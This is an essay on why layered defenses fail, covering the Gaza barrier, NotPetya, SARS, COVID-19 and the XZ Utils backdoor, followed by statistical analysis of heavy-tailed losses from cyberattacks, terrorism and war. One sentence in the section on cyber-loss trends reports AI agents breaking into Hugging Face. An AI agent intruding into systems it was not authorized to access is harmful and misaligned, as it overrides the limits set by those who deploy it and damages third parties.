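Israel began building its barrier around Gaza after the 2014 war revealed how many tunnels Hamas had dug into Israeli territory. The budget was about 5 billion shekels, of which only 122 million, or 2.4%, went to the fence above ground, according to the Jerusalem Post's summary of an investigation by the broadcaster N12. The barrier seems to have worked against tunnels. Israel's Defense Ministry said the barrier disrupted more than 30 of them and stopped Hamas from building new ones.

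The fence had sensors and remote-controlled machine guns, which in theory reduced the need for soldiers. According to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, the army's own investigation found that confidence in the barrier led to fewer troops on the border. Commanders believed that Hamas did not want a large war and would not start one without warning. Their worst-case scenario was an incursion by about 70 attackers at two points.

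On October 7, 2023, about 5,000 people crossed the fence from Gaza into Israel. They killed more than 1,160 people, by Zitun's count, and took around 250 hostages. An early Israeli estimate of 1,400 deaths still appears in some studies. The attackers disabled the fence's sensors by cutting their power or destroying them. A senior officer told N12 that the fence could delay attackers by only 15 minutes and was not built to withstand explosives or even a tractor. The defense ministry replied that the fence was meant to stop infiltration, not a mass breach.

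The belief that Hamas was deterred weakened the intelligence services too. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes how the army's electronic intelligence unit stopped covering Gaza at night and on weekends, and stopped listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies. The barrier, the garrison and the intelligence services could have compensated for one another's failures, but all relied on the same judgment of Hamas's intentions.

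More than a year before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Israeli intelligence obtained a 40-page Hamas plan for a mass invasion and named it Jericho Wall. Border sentries reported that Hamas was practicing attacks on model villages and a model tank. A lieutenant colonel replied "It sounds imaginary to me" when an intelligence sergeant warned that these exercises matched the plan.

In its first published investigation, the army claimed that nobody, even at the lowest level, had seen any sign of the attack in advance. That is hard to reconcile with these warnings. A later review led by the retired general Sami Turgeman concluded that the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence, Israel National News reported. It listed the failure to deal with Jericho Wall among six main causes. After the attack, the army cleared a buffer zone on the Gaza side of the fence.

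### A trusted update

Companies protect their networks by keeping strangers out and installing software updates quickly. Prompt updating is among their most effective defenses because it repairs known flaws, but it also requires them to trust whoever sends the updates.

In June 2017, hackers from Russia's military intelligence agency exploited customers' trust in a software supplier to spread NotPetya. As the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* recounts, they broke into the servers of a small Ukrainian software company and hid the malware in its products, including a widely used accounting program called M.E.Doc. Customers then installed it themselves. Once inside a network, NotPetya spread through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix three months earlier. It also collected passwords from infected machines, which let it reach computers that already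 had the fix. It demanded a $300 ransom as a disguise, but the attackers had little interest in payment.

Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine before NotPetya had done limited damage. One in 2015 cut off electricity to 230,000 people for six hours. NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion in losses across 65 countries. Ukraine, the intended target, lost about $560 million, while the drug company Merck alone lost nearly $2 billion. Ukraine's cyber police later said that antivirus firms had repeatedly warned the company whose software spread NotPetya about its poor security.

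Tom Johansmeyer, the insurance researcher who wrote the article, thinks NotPetya's reputation is exaggerated. He counts 21 cyber catastrophes since 1998, with inflation-adjusted losses of up to $310 billion in total, or an average of nearly $15 billion each. NotPetya's adjusted cost was $11.9 billion. Its victims also recovered, though the shipping company Maersk, one of the largest, needed luck. Maersk lost nearly every copy of the data that controlled access to its network, and rebuilt from one in Ghana that had survived because a power cut had disconnected it.

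The United States responded with sanctions and criminal charges against Russian officers, but the method still worked in 2020, when Russian spies got into American government agencies through an update to SolarWinds software.

### The controls that had stopped SARS

A defense can also fail when there is no attacker. SARS, a coronavirus that spread internationally in 2003, infected about 8,100 people and killed 774. Health workers stopped it within months, without a vaccine, by isolating patients and by tracing and quarantining their contacts. Similar methods ended an Ebola outbreak in Nigeria in 2014 after 20 cases, and an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in South Korea in 2015 after 186 cases.

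These methods work best when people infect few others before they look ill. Suppose each patient would infect R others without controls, and a share s of those infections happens before the patient has noticeable symptoms. If health workers isolate every patient perfectly as soon as symptoms appear, each patient still infects R × s others. The outbreak shrinks only if this number is below 1.

SARS patients were most infectious about a week or more after they fell ill. If each patient would infect 3 others without isolation, and 10% of those infections happen before or without symptoms, perfect isolation of everyone with symptoms reduces the 3 to 0.3. At that rate, 100 cases lead to fewer than one new case in the fourth round of infection. People with COVID-19 were often most infectious around the time their symptoms began, and some never had symptoms. If the share is 45%, which is close to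 some early estimates, each patient infects 1.35 others despite the same perfect isolation, and 100 cases lead to about 2,000 new ones in the tenth round.

Border temperature checks, testing only people with symptoms, and isolating patients at home all relied on symptoms to identify infected people. Contact tracing could find people before they fell ill, but only if tracers reached them within days. In January 2020, doctors in Munich reported that a visitor from Shanghai had infected colleagues before she felt ill. Some officials dismissed the report when it emerged that she had had mild symptoms, although spread from people with mild symptoms that nobody notices is nearly as hard to control as spread from people with none.

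The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 14.9 million deaths by the end of 2021, including deaths from its indirect effects. The old controls still helped Taiwan and New Zealand, which kept deaths very low in 2020 by combining them with strict border quarantine. Taiwan did this before people changed their behavior on a large scale, and New Zealand did it under lockdown. Governments have since amended the International Health Regulations to create a formal "pandemic emergency" alert, and in 2025 they adopted a pandemic treaty.

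### Would the pattern survive a fair comparison?

In at least three of these cases, several layers depended on one mistaken assumption. NotPetya is a less clear example, because the update bypassed the outer defenses and the malware then exploited separate weaknesses inside. The evidence that past success made defenders more confident is strongest for the Gaza barrier. Flynn disputed this for aviation, and SARS seems to have made some of the places it hit hardest more cautious. Taiwan and Hong Kong responded to COVID-19 faster than most of the world, perhaps because they remembered how much damage SARS had done before they contained it.

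The larger difficulty is that all four cases are failures. Suppose 80% of mature defenses, including those that never fail, rely on a single central assumption. Four randomly chosen defenses would all have this trait 41% of the time (0.8^4), so finding it in four failures would mean little. If 20% of defenses had the trait, the chance would be 0.16%, and finding it in all four would be striking. Nobody has measured how common this trait is among defenses that held.

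We also can't tell from four failures how often mature defenses fail. The rate would be one failure per 250 years of operation if they came from 40 comparable defenses that each operated for 25 years, but one per 25,000 years if they came from 4,000 such defenses. A fair estimate would start with a list of defenses drawn up before anyone knew which would fail. START's database comes closer to this for terrorism because it includes unsuccessful plots, but only those that became public. The section on deaths in terrorism and war covers the separate question of how often terrorism reaches the scale of September 11.

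Warnings also look clearer after a disaster. The FAA picked out 100 to 200 classified reports a day for closer review, according to its former intelligence chief. Many of the commission's findings benefited from hindsight, according to AVweb's *…Operational Mayhem*. About six hours before the October 7 attack, Israeli officials learned that dozens of Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards. Hamas had done the same during several exercises, so the officials assumed this was another exercise and left the border forces as they were.

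A warning that is usually false may still justify action. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning sign appears 100 times for every real attack, each alert costs $5 million, and an alert would halve the $10 billion damage from the real attack. Responding every time would cost $500 million and prevent $5 billion in damage, although 99 of the 100 alerts would be false. But repeated alerts tire troops and can be exploited by an enemy. In 2022, the Israeli general Yaron Finkelman concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise by disguising an attack as a drill. In the early hours of October 7, he himself mistook an attack for a drill, according to reporting that Zitun cites.

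A quiet period can also hide near misses. Hamas came close to carrying out its Jericho Wall attack plan on at least two holidays in the two years before October 7, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, and Israeli intelligence did not notice at the time. When those holidays passed without an attack, it would have looked like further evidence that deterrence was working.

### A backdoor found through a half-second delay

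Studying near misses adds cases where the damage never happened. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing database software when he noticed that remote logins to his computer took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Someone had hidden a backdoor in it that could have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected servers without logging in.

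The person responsible, who used the name Jia Tan, had spent more than two years making useful contributions. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operation, pressed the program's overworked volunteer maintainer to accept help, and Jia Tan gained the power to publish new versions. Part of the malicious code was in the packaged releases but not in the public source code, where reviewers would normally look. The rest was in files that looked like test data. As with M.E.Doc, users trusted the code because of who had sent it.

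Test versions of several Linux systems had already included the backdoor, but it had not reached the stable versions that most servers run. Freund said that finding it had required a lot of coincidences. It also required skill, and he could trace the delay to its cause because the software was open source. If he had missed the backdoor, somebody else might have found it later, perhaps after it had spread to far more machines. The damage would then have depended on whether its owners wanted to spy or to destroy, which nobody outside the operation knows.

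The XZ Utils backdoor avoids one kind of selection bias but introduces another, because people can study a near miss only if somebody noticed it. One known case would suggest about 0.1 undiscovered backdoors of this quality if each had a 90% chance of discovery, and about nine if each had a 10% chance.

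## The distribution of damage from cyberattacks

NotPetya was unusually expensive, but a single case can't show how often losses of that size occur. Researchers estimate the frequency from lists of incidents, and their estimates depend partly on what they count. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) counts the personal records, such as credit card and social security numbers, that organizations lost in 956 incidents between 2000 and November 2008. Most of the incidents were in the United States, and the largest exposed more than 90 million records at the retailer TJX.

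### Records lost in each incident

Above about 70,000 records, the sizes followed a power law with a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. At that exponent, an incident ten times as large is only about five times as rare. Maillart and Sornette also fitted a stretched exponential, a more flexible curve that includes the power law as a limiting case, but it did not fit significantly better above 70,000 records. Below that size, the power law did not fit, probably because the list leaves out most small thefts.

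The number of incidents rose steeply until July 2006 and then leveled off, but the proportions of small and large incidents hardly changed. These proportions were also similar for businesses, schools and universities, government agencies and medical organizations.

Because the exponent (0.7) is below 1, total losses tend to grow faster than the number of incidents. If incidents occur at a constant rate, total losses after time t grow roughly as t^(1/0.7), so doubling the period multiplies them by about 2.7. A longer period is more likely to include a giant loss, so the internet can seem to be getting more dangerous even when the underlying risk is constant.

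Maillart and Sornette attribute the low exponent to the enormous variation in the size of organizations. The largest losses grew roughly as the number of employees raised to the power 1.3, so they were about 20 times as large in organizations with ten times as many employees. They infer that attackers who have broken in need little more effort to steal many records than to steal a few. If so, the size of the loss depends mainly on how many records the organization holds, which is also the most it can lose.

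### Losses in dollars

For an insurer, the cost matters more than the number of records. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, studied 3,792 losses from 2008 to 2020 in a database compiled by the company Advisen. They estimated the tail exponent a with Hill's method, which compares the k largest losses with the next one down:

1/a = (1/k) × [ln(x₁/x₍ₖ₊₁₎) + … + ln(xₖ/x₍ₖ₊₁₎)]

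For example, suppose the four largest losses are $100 million, $30 million, $15 million and $10 million. Dividing each of the first three by the fourth and taking natural logarithms gives 2.30, 1.10 and 0.41. Their average is 1.27, and the estimated exponent is the reciprocal of that, about 0.8. In practice, researchers use many more losses and repeat the calculation for different values of k.

Malavasi and colleagues found exponents below 1 for most types of incident and most business sectors, and concluded that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean. Peters and colleagues, the same six researchers, later applied several other methods to losses from the same database. One method gave exponents between 0.09 and 0.38 for every sector. These values are too low to take literally, because the method fits the whole range of losses, which starts at $1 in the information industry. The two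 papers count as one body of evidence because they share a database.

Insurers usually start from the expected payout when they price a policy. If losses had an infinite mean, no premium would be high enough for a policy without a payout limit. Pooling many policies would also raise the reserves needed for each one. For independent power-law losses with exponent a, the value at risk of N equal policies is roughly N^(1/a) times that of one policy, at a high confidence level. With an exponent of 2, ten policies need about 3.2 times the reserves of one, so each policy needs less than it would alone. With an exponent of 0.7, they need about 27 times as much. When Peters and colleagues simulated an insurer covering five industries, its value at risk was about 1.3 to 1.9 times what the industries' separate values implied. A ratio below 1 would have meant that pooling reduced the risk.

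Insurers can avoid infinite expected payouts by capping what they pay, but the loss above the cap then falls on the victim or the government.

The average cost of a cyberattack can change severalfold depending on whether the sample includes a few enormous losses. Malavasi and colleagues report a mean of $21.2 million for 159 disruptions of networks and websites. Peters and colleagues report a mean of $7.9 million for 207 such disruptions, selected differently from the same database.

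Victims may never have paid some of those reported sums in full, so Peters and colleagues also recalculated the exponents without the few largest losses. They used a version of Hill's method that corrects for the missing values. If losses followed a true power law, the estimates should have stayed about the same. In finance and administrative services, they rose above 1, which implies a finite mean. In the information industry, professional services and public administration, the tails mostly remained heavy, but the estimates depended strongly on which losses the calculation included.

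For a company with $1 billion that wanted to insure $100 million of it, removing the largest losses from the data cut the calculated premium by up to 86% in finance and by more than 99% in three other industries. The evidence for heavy tails is therefore strong, but the evidence for an infinite mean depends partly on a few uncertain entries.

### Attacks compared with accidents

*The drivers of cyber risk* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, began with 115,415 incidents from the Advisen data. Only 3,228 had the cost and company details the analysis required. About 40% of these were malicious, such as hacking, and the rest were mostly accidents, errors or companies' own violations of privacy. The median cost was about $100,000, the mean was $12.4 million, and the largest was $4 billion.

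Aldasoro and colleagues modeled the logarithm of an incident's cost, controlling for the company's revenue, the number of linked incidents, the year, the industry and the type of incident. Ordinary regression estimates how malicious intent changes the average, while quantile regression estimates how it changes a chosen point in the distribution, such as the cost that only one in ten comparable incidents exceeds. A quantile coefficient of b means that the cost at that point is e^b times as high for malicious incidents as for comparable non-malicious ones. The percentages below are converted from the published coefficients and standard errors.

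| Point in the distribution | Coefficient | Cost of malicious incidents compared with others | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the logarithm | −0.511 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 4% higher |
| 25% | −1.007 | 63% lower | 75% to 46% lower |
| 50% (median) | −0.512 | 40% lower | 69% lower to 17% higher |
| 75% | −0.193 | 18% lower | 45% lower to 24% higher |
| 90% | 0.521 | 68% higher | 9% to 159% higher |

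The typical case and the tail differ in the measured data, with malicious incidents costing less than other incidents in the lower part of the distribution and more near the top. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that companies stop most attackers before they do much harm, while the few who get through can cause extensive damage. This explanation is plausible, but the data do not record how far each attacker got, and they omit attacks that failed completely or whose cost nobody published.

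The claim that malicious incidents cost less "on average" refers to the average logarithm of the cost, which gives large losses much less weight than an average in dollars does. Suppose nine accidents cost $100,000 each and the tenth costs $10 million, while nine attacks cost $50,000 each and the tenth costs $20 million. The attacks cost 43% less by the average logarithm, even though their mean cost in dollars is 88% higher.

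The difference in the average logarithm also depends on the regression's controls. When the regression controls only for the year, malicious incidents cost 6% less, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The results at the 25th and 90th percentiles are statistically clearer. But the 90th percentile is still far below the worst losses. About 320 of the 3,228 incidents lie above it, and an attack that threatened a whole country would cause far larger losses than any of them.

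Cloud computing, where companies rent computers and storage from a provider, may also reduce typical damage while making the worst case worse. Aldasoro and colleagues found that each additional percentage point of companies using the cloud in an industry was associated with about 1.5% lower costs from cyber incidents. They warn, based on reasoning about shared systems rather than their data, that reliance on a few providers could let one failure hit many companies at once.

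### The record of the largest events

Most Advisen entries describe what one organization lost. To measure events that hit many organizations, Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, extended his earlier count of 21 cyber catastrophes to 24, covering 1998 to 2024. Each had many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Adding up his final estimates by period gives the following totals:

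| Period | Events | Total loss | Largest event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 14 | $293 billion | SoBig, $73 billion |
| 2005–2010 | 3 | $39 billion | Storm Worm, $17.5 billion |
| 2011–2017 | 3 | $19 billion | NotPetya, $13 billion |
| 2018–2024 | 4 | $5 billion | CrowdStrike, $1.7 billion |

The total for 27 years of cyber catastrophes is about $356 billion, although a summary elsewhere in the paper adds up to $378 billion. The paper puts losses from natural disasters in 2024 at $320 billion, while Johansmeyer's talk *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026) puts that year's natural disaster losses at $636 billion. One year of natural disasters therefore cost roughly as much as 27 years of cyber catastrophes by the first figure, and considerably more by the second.

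The decline is unlikely to be pure luck. The nine events that cost more than $15 billion each all happened by 2008. If such events had continued at the same average rate of nine in 27 years, the chance of none in the next 16 years would be about 0.5%.

But some of the decline may come from poor estimates. The figures used for SoBig, MyDoom and Klez were chosen based on estimates from mi2g, a security firm whose critics accused it of spreading fear. Those three events make up more than half of the total, and mi2g did not publish its method with the estimates. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, Johansmeyer picked $1 billion from a range of "$250 million to several billion" and calls the choice a kind of guesswork. Estimates for NotPetya run from $3 billion to $57 billion.

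The estimates of recent losses may be too low. For the attack on Change Healthcare, Johansmeyer uses an April 2024 estimate of $1.6 billion, but Change Healthcare's parent company later reported a cost of about $3 billion. Even if the estimates for all four recent events were doubled, they would still be far below those for the early events. If mi2g's figures for the early events are too high, the decline was less steep, but the worst event on record was also less severe.

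Typical losses seem to have grown while the largest outbreaks became smaller. Malavasi and colleagues found that both the mean and the median loss rose between 2008 and 2020, and Aldasoro and colleagues found a similar rise in the cost of an incident since 2008. However, an earlier study by Eling and Wirfs found a decline. If the rise is real, the pattern is the reverse of the one people fear from AI. Johansmeyer's data end in 2024, well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

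### Why the findings differ

James Lewis, a security scholar at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, maintains that no cyber catastrophe has ever occurred. He and Johansmeyer disagree mostly about what "catastrophe" means. Johansmeyer takes the word from insurers, who apply it to about 70 events a year that damage property in the United States, most of them minor. Johansmeyer agrees that no cyberattack has changed society, and thinks a devastating one is unlikely.

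Johansmeyer cites two scenarios with much larger losses from Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. In one, a cyberattack blacks out the northeastern United States and costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. In the other, a broad attack on the world's financial system costs $3.5 trillion over five years, 48 times the cost of SoBig. Johansmeyer gives such scenarios little credence because they extrapolate far beyond the limited data.

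The historical record cannot establish how likely such a loss is. Fitting a power law to all 24 of Johansmeyer's events gives a tail exponent of about 0.5, while fitting only the nine above $15 billion gives about 1.5. If these curves continued without limit and the average rate of events stayed constant, the first would imply a $3.5 trillion event about once in 70 years, and the second less than once in 10,000 years. The absence of such an event so far doesn't help much either, because even if a trillion-dollar attack happened every nine years on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 27 years.

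The units also differ, because Maillart and Sornette's exponent of 0.7 describes lost records rather than dollars, and the cost per record varies. If the cost of an incident is proportional to the number of records raised to the power c, the tail exponent in dollars is 0.7/c. If cost is directly proportional to records, c is 1 and the exponent remains 0.7. If an incident with 100 times as many records costs only ten times as much, c is 0.5, the exponent is 1.4, and the mean cost is finite. Malavasi and colleagues cite a study that found a relationship of this general form, but add that researchers still disagree about it.

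Very large losses at single companies are also compatible with modest losses across the economy because Johansmeyer excludes incidents with a single victim, such as the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. Such incidents account for many of the largest losses in company data. A $5 billion loss can dominate the average for an industry and still be small compared with a national economy.

Physical limits also cap the damage from a cyberattack. A virus can damage only computers that it can reach and that have the flaw it exploits, and much of the cost depends on how long those computers stay out of use. Victims with intact backups can often restore software and data within days or weeks, whereas a destroyed power station takes much longer to replace. These limits truncate the distribution, so its true mean is finite. However, nobody knows exactly where the limits lie, and they rise as more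 of the economy depends on the same software. An attack that used computers to destroy physical equipment could also cause losses that backups couldn't reverse.

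## The distribution of deaths in terrorism and war

Deaths are easier to compare across decades than dollar losses, and researchers have studied their distribution for longer. In 1948, the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson reported that the sizes of wars roughly follow a power law. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, found the same pattern in terrorist attacks since 1968. They argued that attacks like September 11, which many people consider outliers, fit the same pattern as smaller ones, because one smooth curve described both the moderately large attacks and the very largest. If they are right, data on smaller attacks can help estimate how often to expect a catastrophic one.

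### The chance of an attack the size of September 11

The September 11, 2001 attack on New York killed 2,749 people, more than five times as many as the next deadliest attack in the RAND-MIPT database, a 2007 truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) uses this database, which lists 13,274 deadly events from 1968 to 2007, to estimate the chance of at least one attack as large as the one on New York anywhere in the world during that period.

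The curve is fitted only to the tail, because small attacks would otherwise dominate the result. Above ten deaths, a power law with a tail exponent of 1.4 fits well. If the same power law held from one death upward, 4.0% of deadly attacks would kill ten or more people, but the actual share is 7.5%.

There were 994 attacks with at least ten deaths. The chance that any given one of them kills at least 2,749 people is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. The chance that at least one of the 994 does so is 1 − (1 − 1/2,600)^994, or about 32%. Starting the curve at one death instead of ten lowers this to 18%.

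This calculation treats the exponent as known. To allow for uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack from the list and had a computer draw a new list of the same length at random, in which some attacks appeared several times and others not at all. They fitted the curve to the new list, calculated the probability, and repeated the process 10,000 times. The average is their estimate, and the spread shows how much it depends on which attacks happened to occur. They also tried two other heavy-tailed curves:

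| Curve fitted to the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, from 10 deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, starting point chosen anew each time | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential, from 10 deaths | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Log-normal, from 10 deaths | 11% | 6% to 17% |

The log-normal and the stretched exponential eventually fall faster than any power law, but over the range of the data the three curves nearly coincide. Statistical tests could not reject any of them, although the 2007 study had rejected the log-normal. Clauset and Woodard therefore give a range of probabilities, from 11% to 35%, and conclude that the attack was not an outlier, which they define as an event with a probability below 1%.

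Other choices of data and method give a wider range of estimates. The Global Terrorism Database, which uses a broader definition of terrorism, puts the chance at 53%. Fitting a separate curve for each type of weapon gives 56%. For attacks in rich countries alone, the chance is about 3% if the start of the tail is estimated from the data and 22% if it is set at ten deaths. All of these estimates are above 1%, so they support the claim that September 11 was not an outlier much more strongly than they support any particular figure.

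### Why terrorism might follow a power law

Knowing why the curve has its shape would make it easier to trust beyond the largest recorded attack. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) describes two proposed explanations.

One possible explanation for the heavy tail in deaths from terrorism is a race between plotters and police. The longer a group plans, the more people it could kill, but the less likely the plot is to survive. Suppose the potential deaths double every month and 38% of plots survive each month. Each time the death toll doubles, attacks at least that deadly become 38% as common, which gives a tail exponent of 1.4, because 2^(−1.4) is 0.38. If better policing cut the survival rate to 25%, the exponent would rise to 2. If plotters instead worked twice as fast and 38% of plots still survived each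 month, the exponent would fall to 0.7, and the mean number of deaths per attack would become infinite.

In the other explanation, terrorist cells merge and break up at random, and the number of people an attack kills is proportional to the size of the cell. This produces a tail exponent of 1.5, close to the measured value. Clauset and Wiegel show that the exponent stays at 1.5 however the cells break up, so police would not make the tail lighter by breaking up more of them.

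The explanations differ on whether policing can make the largest attacks rarer relative to ordinary ones, a question central to the tail-case balance. Both models can produce an exponent near 1.4, so the exponent alone can't settle it. The merging model also relies on assumptions that nobody had systematically tested, such as that new recruits immediately replace every terrorist who is killed or arrested. Its link between cell size and deaths looks doubtful for September 11, when 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people.

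### Criticisms of the estimate

In *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, one of the comments the journal printed on the estimate, Mohler (2013) argues that the method can fit the middle of the tail well and the far end badly. Clauset and Woodard choose the starting point of the tail that minimizes the largest gap between the curve and the data, measured in percentage points. If 0.1% of attacks exceed some size and the curve predicts 1%, the gap is less than one percentage point, so it counts for less than a two-point gap in the middle of the tail, even though the prediction is ten times too high.

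Mohler found such a misfit among the 40 to 50 deadliest attacks with explosives. When he fitted a separate power law to those that killed more than 80 people, the estimated chance of a bombing as deadly as September 11 fell from 37% to about 4%. But he chose the cutoff by eye, and he accepts that the 43 attacks above it may be too few to estimate the tail.

He also notes that the original curve, with a tail exponent of 1.4, implies a 5% chance that the deadliest of 994 attacks kills more than about 12,000 people, and a 1% chance that it kills more than 37,000. If no attacker could kill that many people with knives or guns, the power law must fail for those weapons at some lower death toll.

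The uncertainty ranges may also be too narrow. In another comment under the same title, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) generated artificial data for which they knew the true probability, and counted how often a 90% range contained it. The ranges worked about as intended in four of six setups, but contained the true value only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two.

In another comment, Gill (2013) doubts that attacks over 40 years came from one unchanging distribution. Groups such as West Germany's Baader-Meinhof gang disappeared, while terrorism spread in Eastern Europe after the Soviet Union collapsed. He adds that deaths don't fully measure an attack's effect. The murder of a soldier in London in May 2013 drew far more attention in the West than a series of attacks in Iraq that killed 449 people.

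The database also omits plots that failed. Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that their probabilities therefore depend on the defenses of the time and could change if those defenses change.

In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard defend the power law as the only proposed curve with published explanations. They also warn that more flexible curves, such as Mohler's, can fit noise, because fewer attacks remain as the starting point rises. This warning is persuasive for a sample of 43 attacks, but the appeal to explanations is weaker because researchers had not established that either explanation was correct.

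### How the forecast turned out

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11 between 2012 and 2021, for three possible rates of terrorism:

| Deadly attacks a year | Log-normal | Stretched exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (average of 1998–2002) | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| 2,000 (level of 2007) | 19% | 31% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 82% | 94% |

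The rate of attacks matters because it can change quickly. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan. The share that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8%, so large attacks increased roughly as fast as small ones. Mohler's forecast of the rate was closest to the middle scenario.

No single attack in those ten years killed 2,749 people. The deadliest was probably the Islamic State's massacre of captured recruits at Camp Speicher in Iraq in June 2014, with estimates of up to about 1,700 deaths. The group's assault on the Yazidis around Sinjar in August 2014 killed roughly 3,000 people by one estimate, including those who died while trapped on a mountain. But RAND-MIPT would count that assault as many attacks, because it lasted for days and covered many villages, and RAND-MIPT counts each target, place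 and day separately.

The absence of such an attack is weak evidence against the power law. At 2,000 attacks a year, the chance of none was 54% under the power law and 81% under the log-normal. Someone who thought the two curves equally likely in 2012 should now give the log-normal only about a 60% chance. At 10,000 attacks a year, the chance of none under the power law would have been only 6%, so the absence would be strong evidence against it. Terrorism did increase until about 2014, but databases count attacks so differently that it is hard to tell which scenario came closest. The Global Terrorism Database has 38,255 deadly events for 1970 to 2007, almost three times as many as RAND-MIPT has for a slightly longer period.

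White (2013), another commenter, uses American presidents to show that forecasts from past frequencies can fail badly. Nobody had assassinated a president by 1864, so a forecast based on that record would have been zero assassinations in the next 40 years. Assassins then killed three of the ten presidents who served between 1865 and 1901. By White's calculation, a forecast made in 1902 from the previous 40 years would have been five assassinations in the 20th century, but there was only one.

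### Extending the curves to extinction

Human extinction would kill about 3 million times as many people as the attack on New York. Clauset and Woodard do not extend their power law for terrorism that far. If it held up to 8 billion deaths, and attacks with at least ten deaths continued at 25 a year, the yearly chance of extinction would be 25 × (8 billion/10)^(−1.4), or roughly 1 in 100 billion.

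Wars have a much heavier tail than terrorist attacks. Published fits to battle deaths put the tail exponent between about 0.35 and 0.74. At an exponent of 0.5, a war ten times as large is only about three times as rare, compared with 25 times for terrorist attacks.

In his book *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to battle deaths in wars since 1816. Under that fit, a new war has about a 0.5% chance of becoming twice as deadly as the Second World War, and about a 0.03% chance of killing 8 billion people. A new war has begun about every two years. At that rate, the chance of a war that kills 8 billion people is about 0.015% per year, or 1.2% by the end of the century.

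Vasco Grilo, who also questioned whether the worst wars had become deadlier, estimated a much lower risk of extinction. His fits gave a yearly chance of about 6 × 10^(−14) for war, or once in 16 trillion years, and around 10^(−15) for terrorism. Extinction through war is more than 2 billion times as likely under Braumoeller's curve as under Grilo's estimate.

### Why the war estimates differ so much

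The most important choice is which part of the tail to fit. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo (2024) tested this by fitting power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years, using estimates of the share of humanity that died in conflicts each year from 1400 to 2000. The figure for the worst 33 years comes from a later discussion of the same data.

| Years included in the fit | Yearly chance of extinction |
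|---|---|
| Worst 48% of years | about 1 in 8,000 |
| Years in which at least 0.1% of humanity died (22%) | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Worst 33 years | about 1 in 6 billion |
| Worst 32 years | about 1 in 110 billion |

The tail bends downward beyond about 0.1% of humanity killed in a year, where deadlier years become rare much faster. The implied tail exponent rises from roughly 1 in the top row to roughly 4 in the bottom row. Killing everyone in one year would be about 250 times as deadly as the least deadly of the worst 33 years. A year 250 times as deadly is 250 times as rare at an exponent of 1, but about 4 billion times as rare at an exponent of 4.

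Grilo gives more weight to the far end of the tail because it is closest to extinction, and considers 32 years a large enough sample. But using 32 years instead of 33 makes the estimated probability of extinction 19 times lower. About 30 years have death rates between 0.6% and 1% of humanity, and Grilo attributes the highest rates to the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, so most of these years may come from that one war. If so, they are not 30 independent observations, and the steep drop may reflect how that war's deaths were spread over time more than it reflects the limits of war.

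That war's estimated death rates also depend on a guess about how many deaths the historical records omit. Grilo scaled up the early figures using rough estimates from Peter Brecke, who compiled the data. Grilo assumed that the records capture 4% of deaths in 1400, 10% in 1700 and all of them by 2000, which multiplies the recorded deaths of 1630 by about 12. Without this correction, the worst years are those of the two world wars.

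Grilo also measures deaths as a yearly share of the population, whereas Braumoeller counts battle deaths per war. Grilo argues that a war could kill 8 billion people over a century without causing extinction, because people would still be having children. The world's population grew during both world wars. The researcher Stephen Clare, who had used Braumoeller's results to estimate the risk of extinction, objected that the years of one war are not independent. The choice of measure makes little difference when a power law is fitted. Grilo's fit to yearly shares since 1816 gave a yearly extinction risk of 0.0122%, and Clare's estimate from deaths per war was 0.0124%.

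There are plausible reasons for a downward bend. Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued in 2004 that the largest wars are rarer than a power law predicts because public pressure to end a war grows with its size, and enormous wars become too complicated to manage. The curve must also bend eventually because a war can't kill more people than are alive, as Grilo points out, but this doesn't explain why the bend would begin at 0.1% of humanity, a thousandth of that limit.

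Grilo's results also depend on how he combines the distributions he fits. For the 1400–2000 data, he fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of the years. Across these, the median yearly chance of extinction was zero and the mean was about 0.6%. Neither is a reasonable estimate by itself, because zero would make extinction through war impossible and 0.6% a year would have given humanity less than a 3% chance of surviving those 601 years. Grilo puts more weight on the power laws fitted to the worst years.

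### The chance that the model is wrong

Clare accepted that his original estimate of about 1% for the rest of the century was too high, but he thought Grilo had overcorrected. He and other critics replied that a figure as small as 10^(−14) doesn't account for the chance that the model behind it is wrong.

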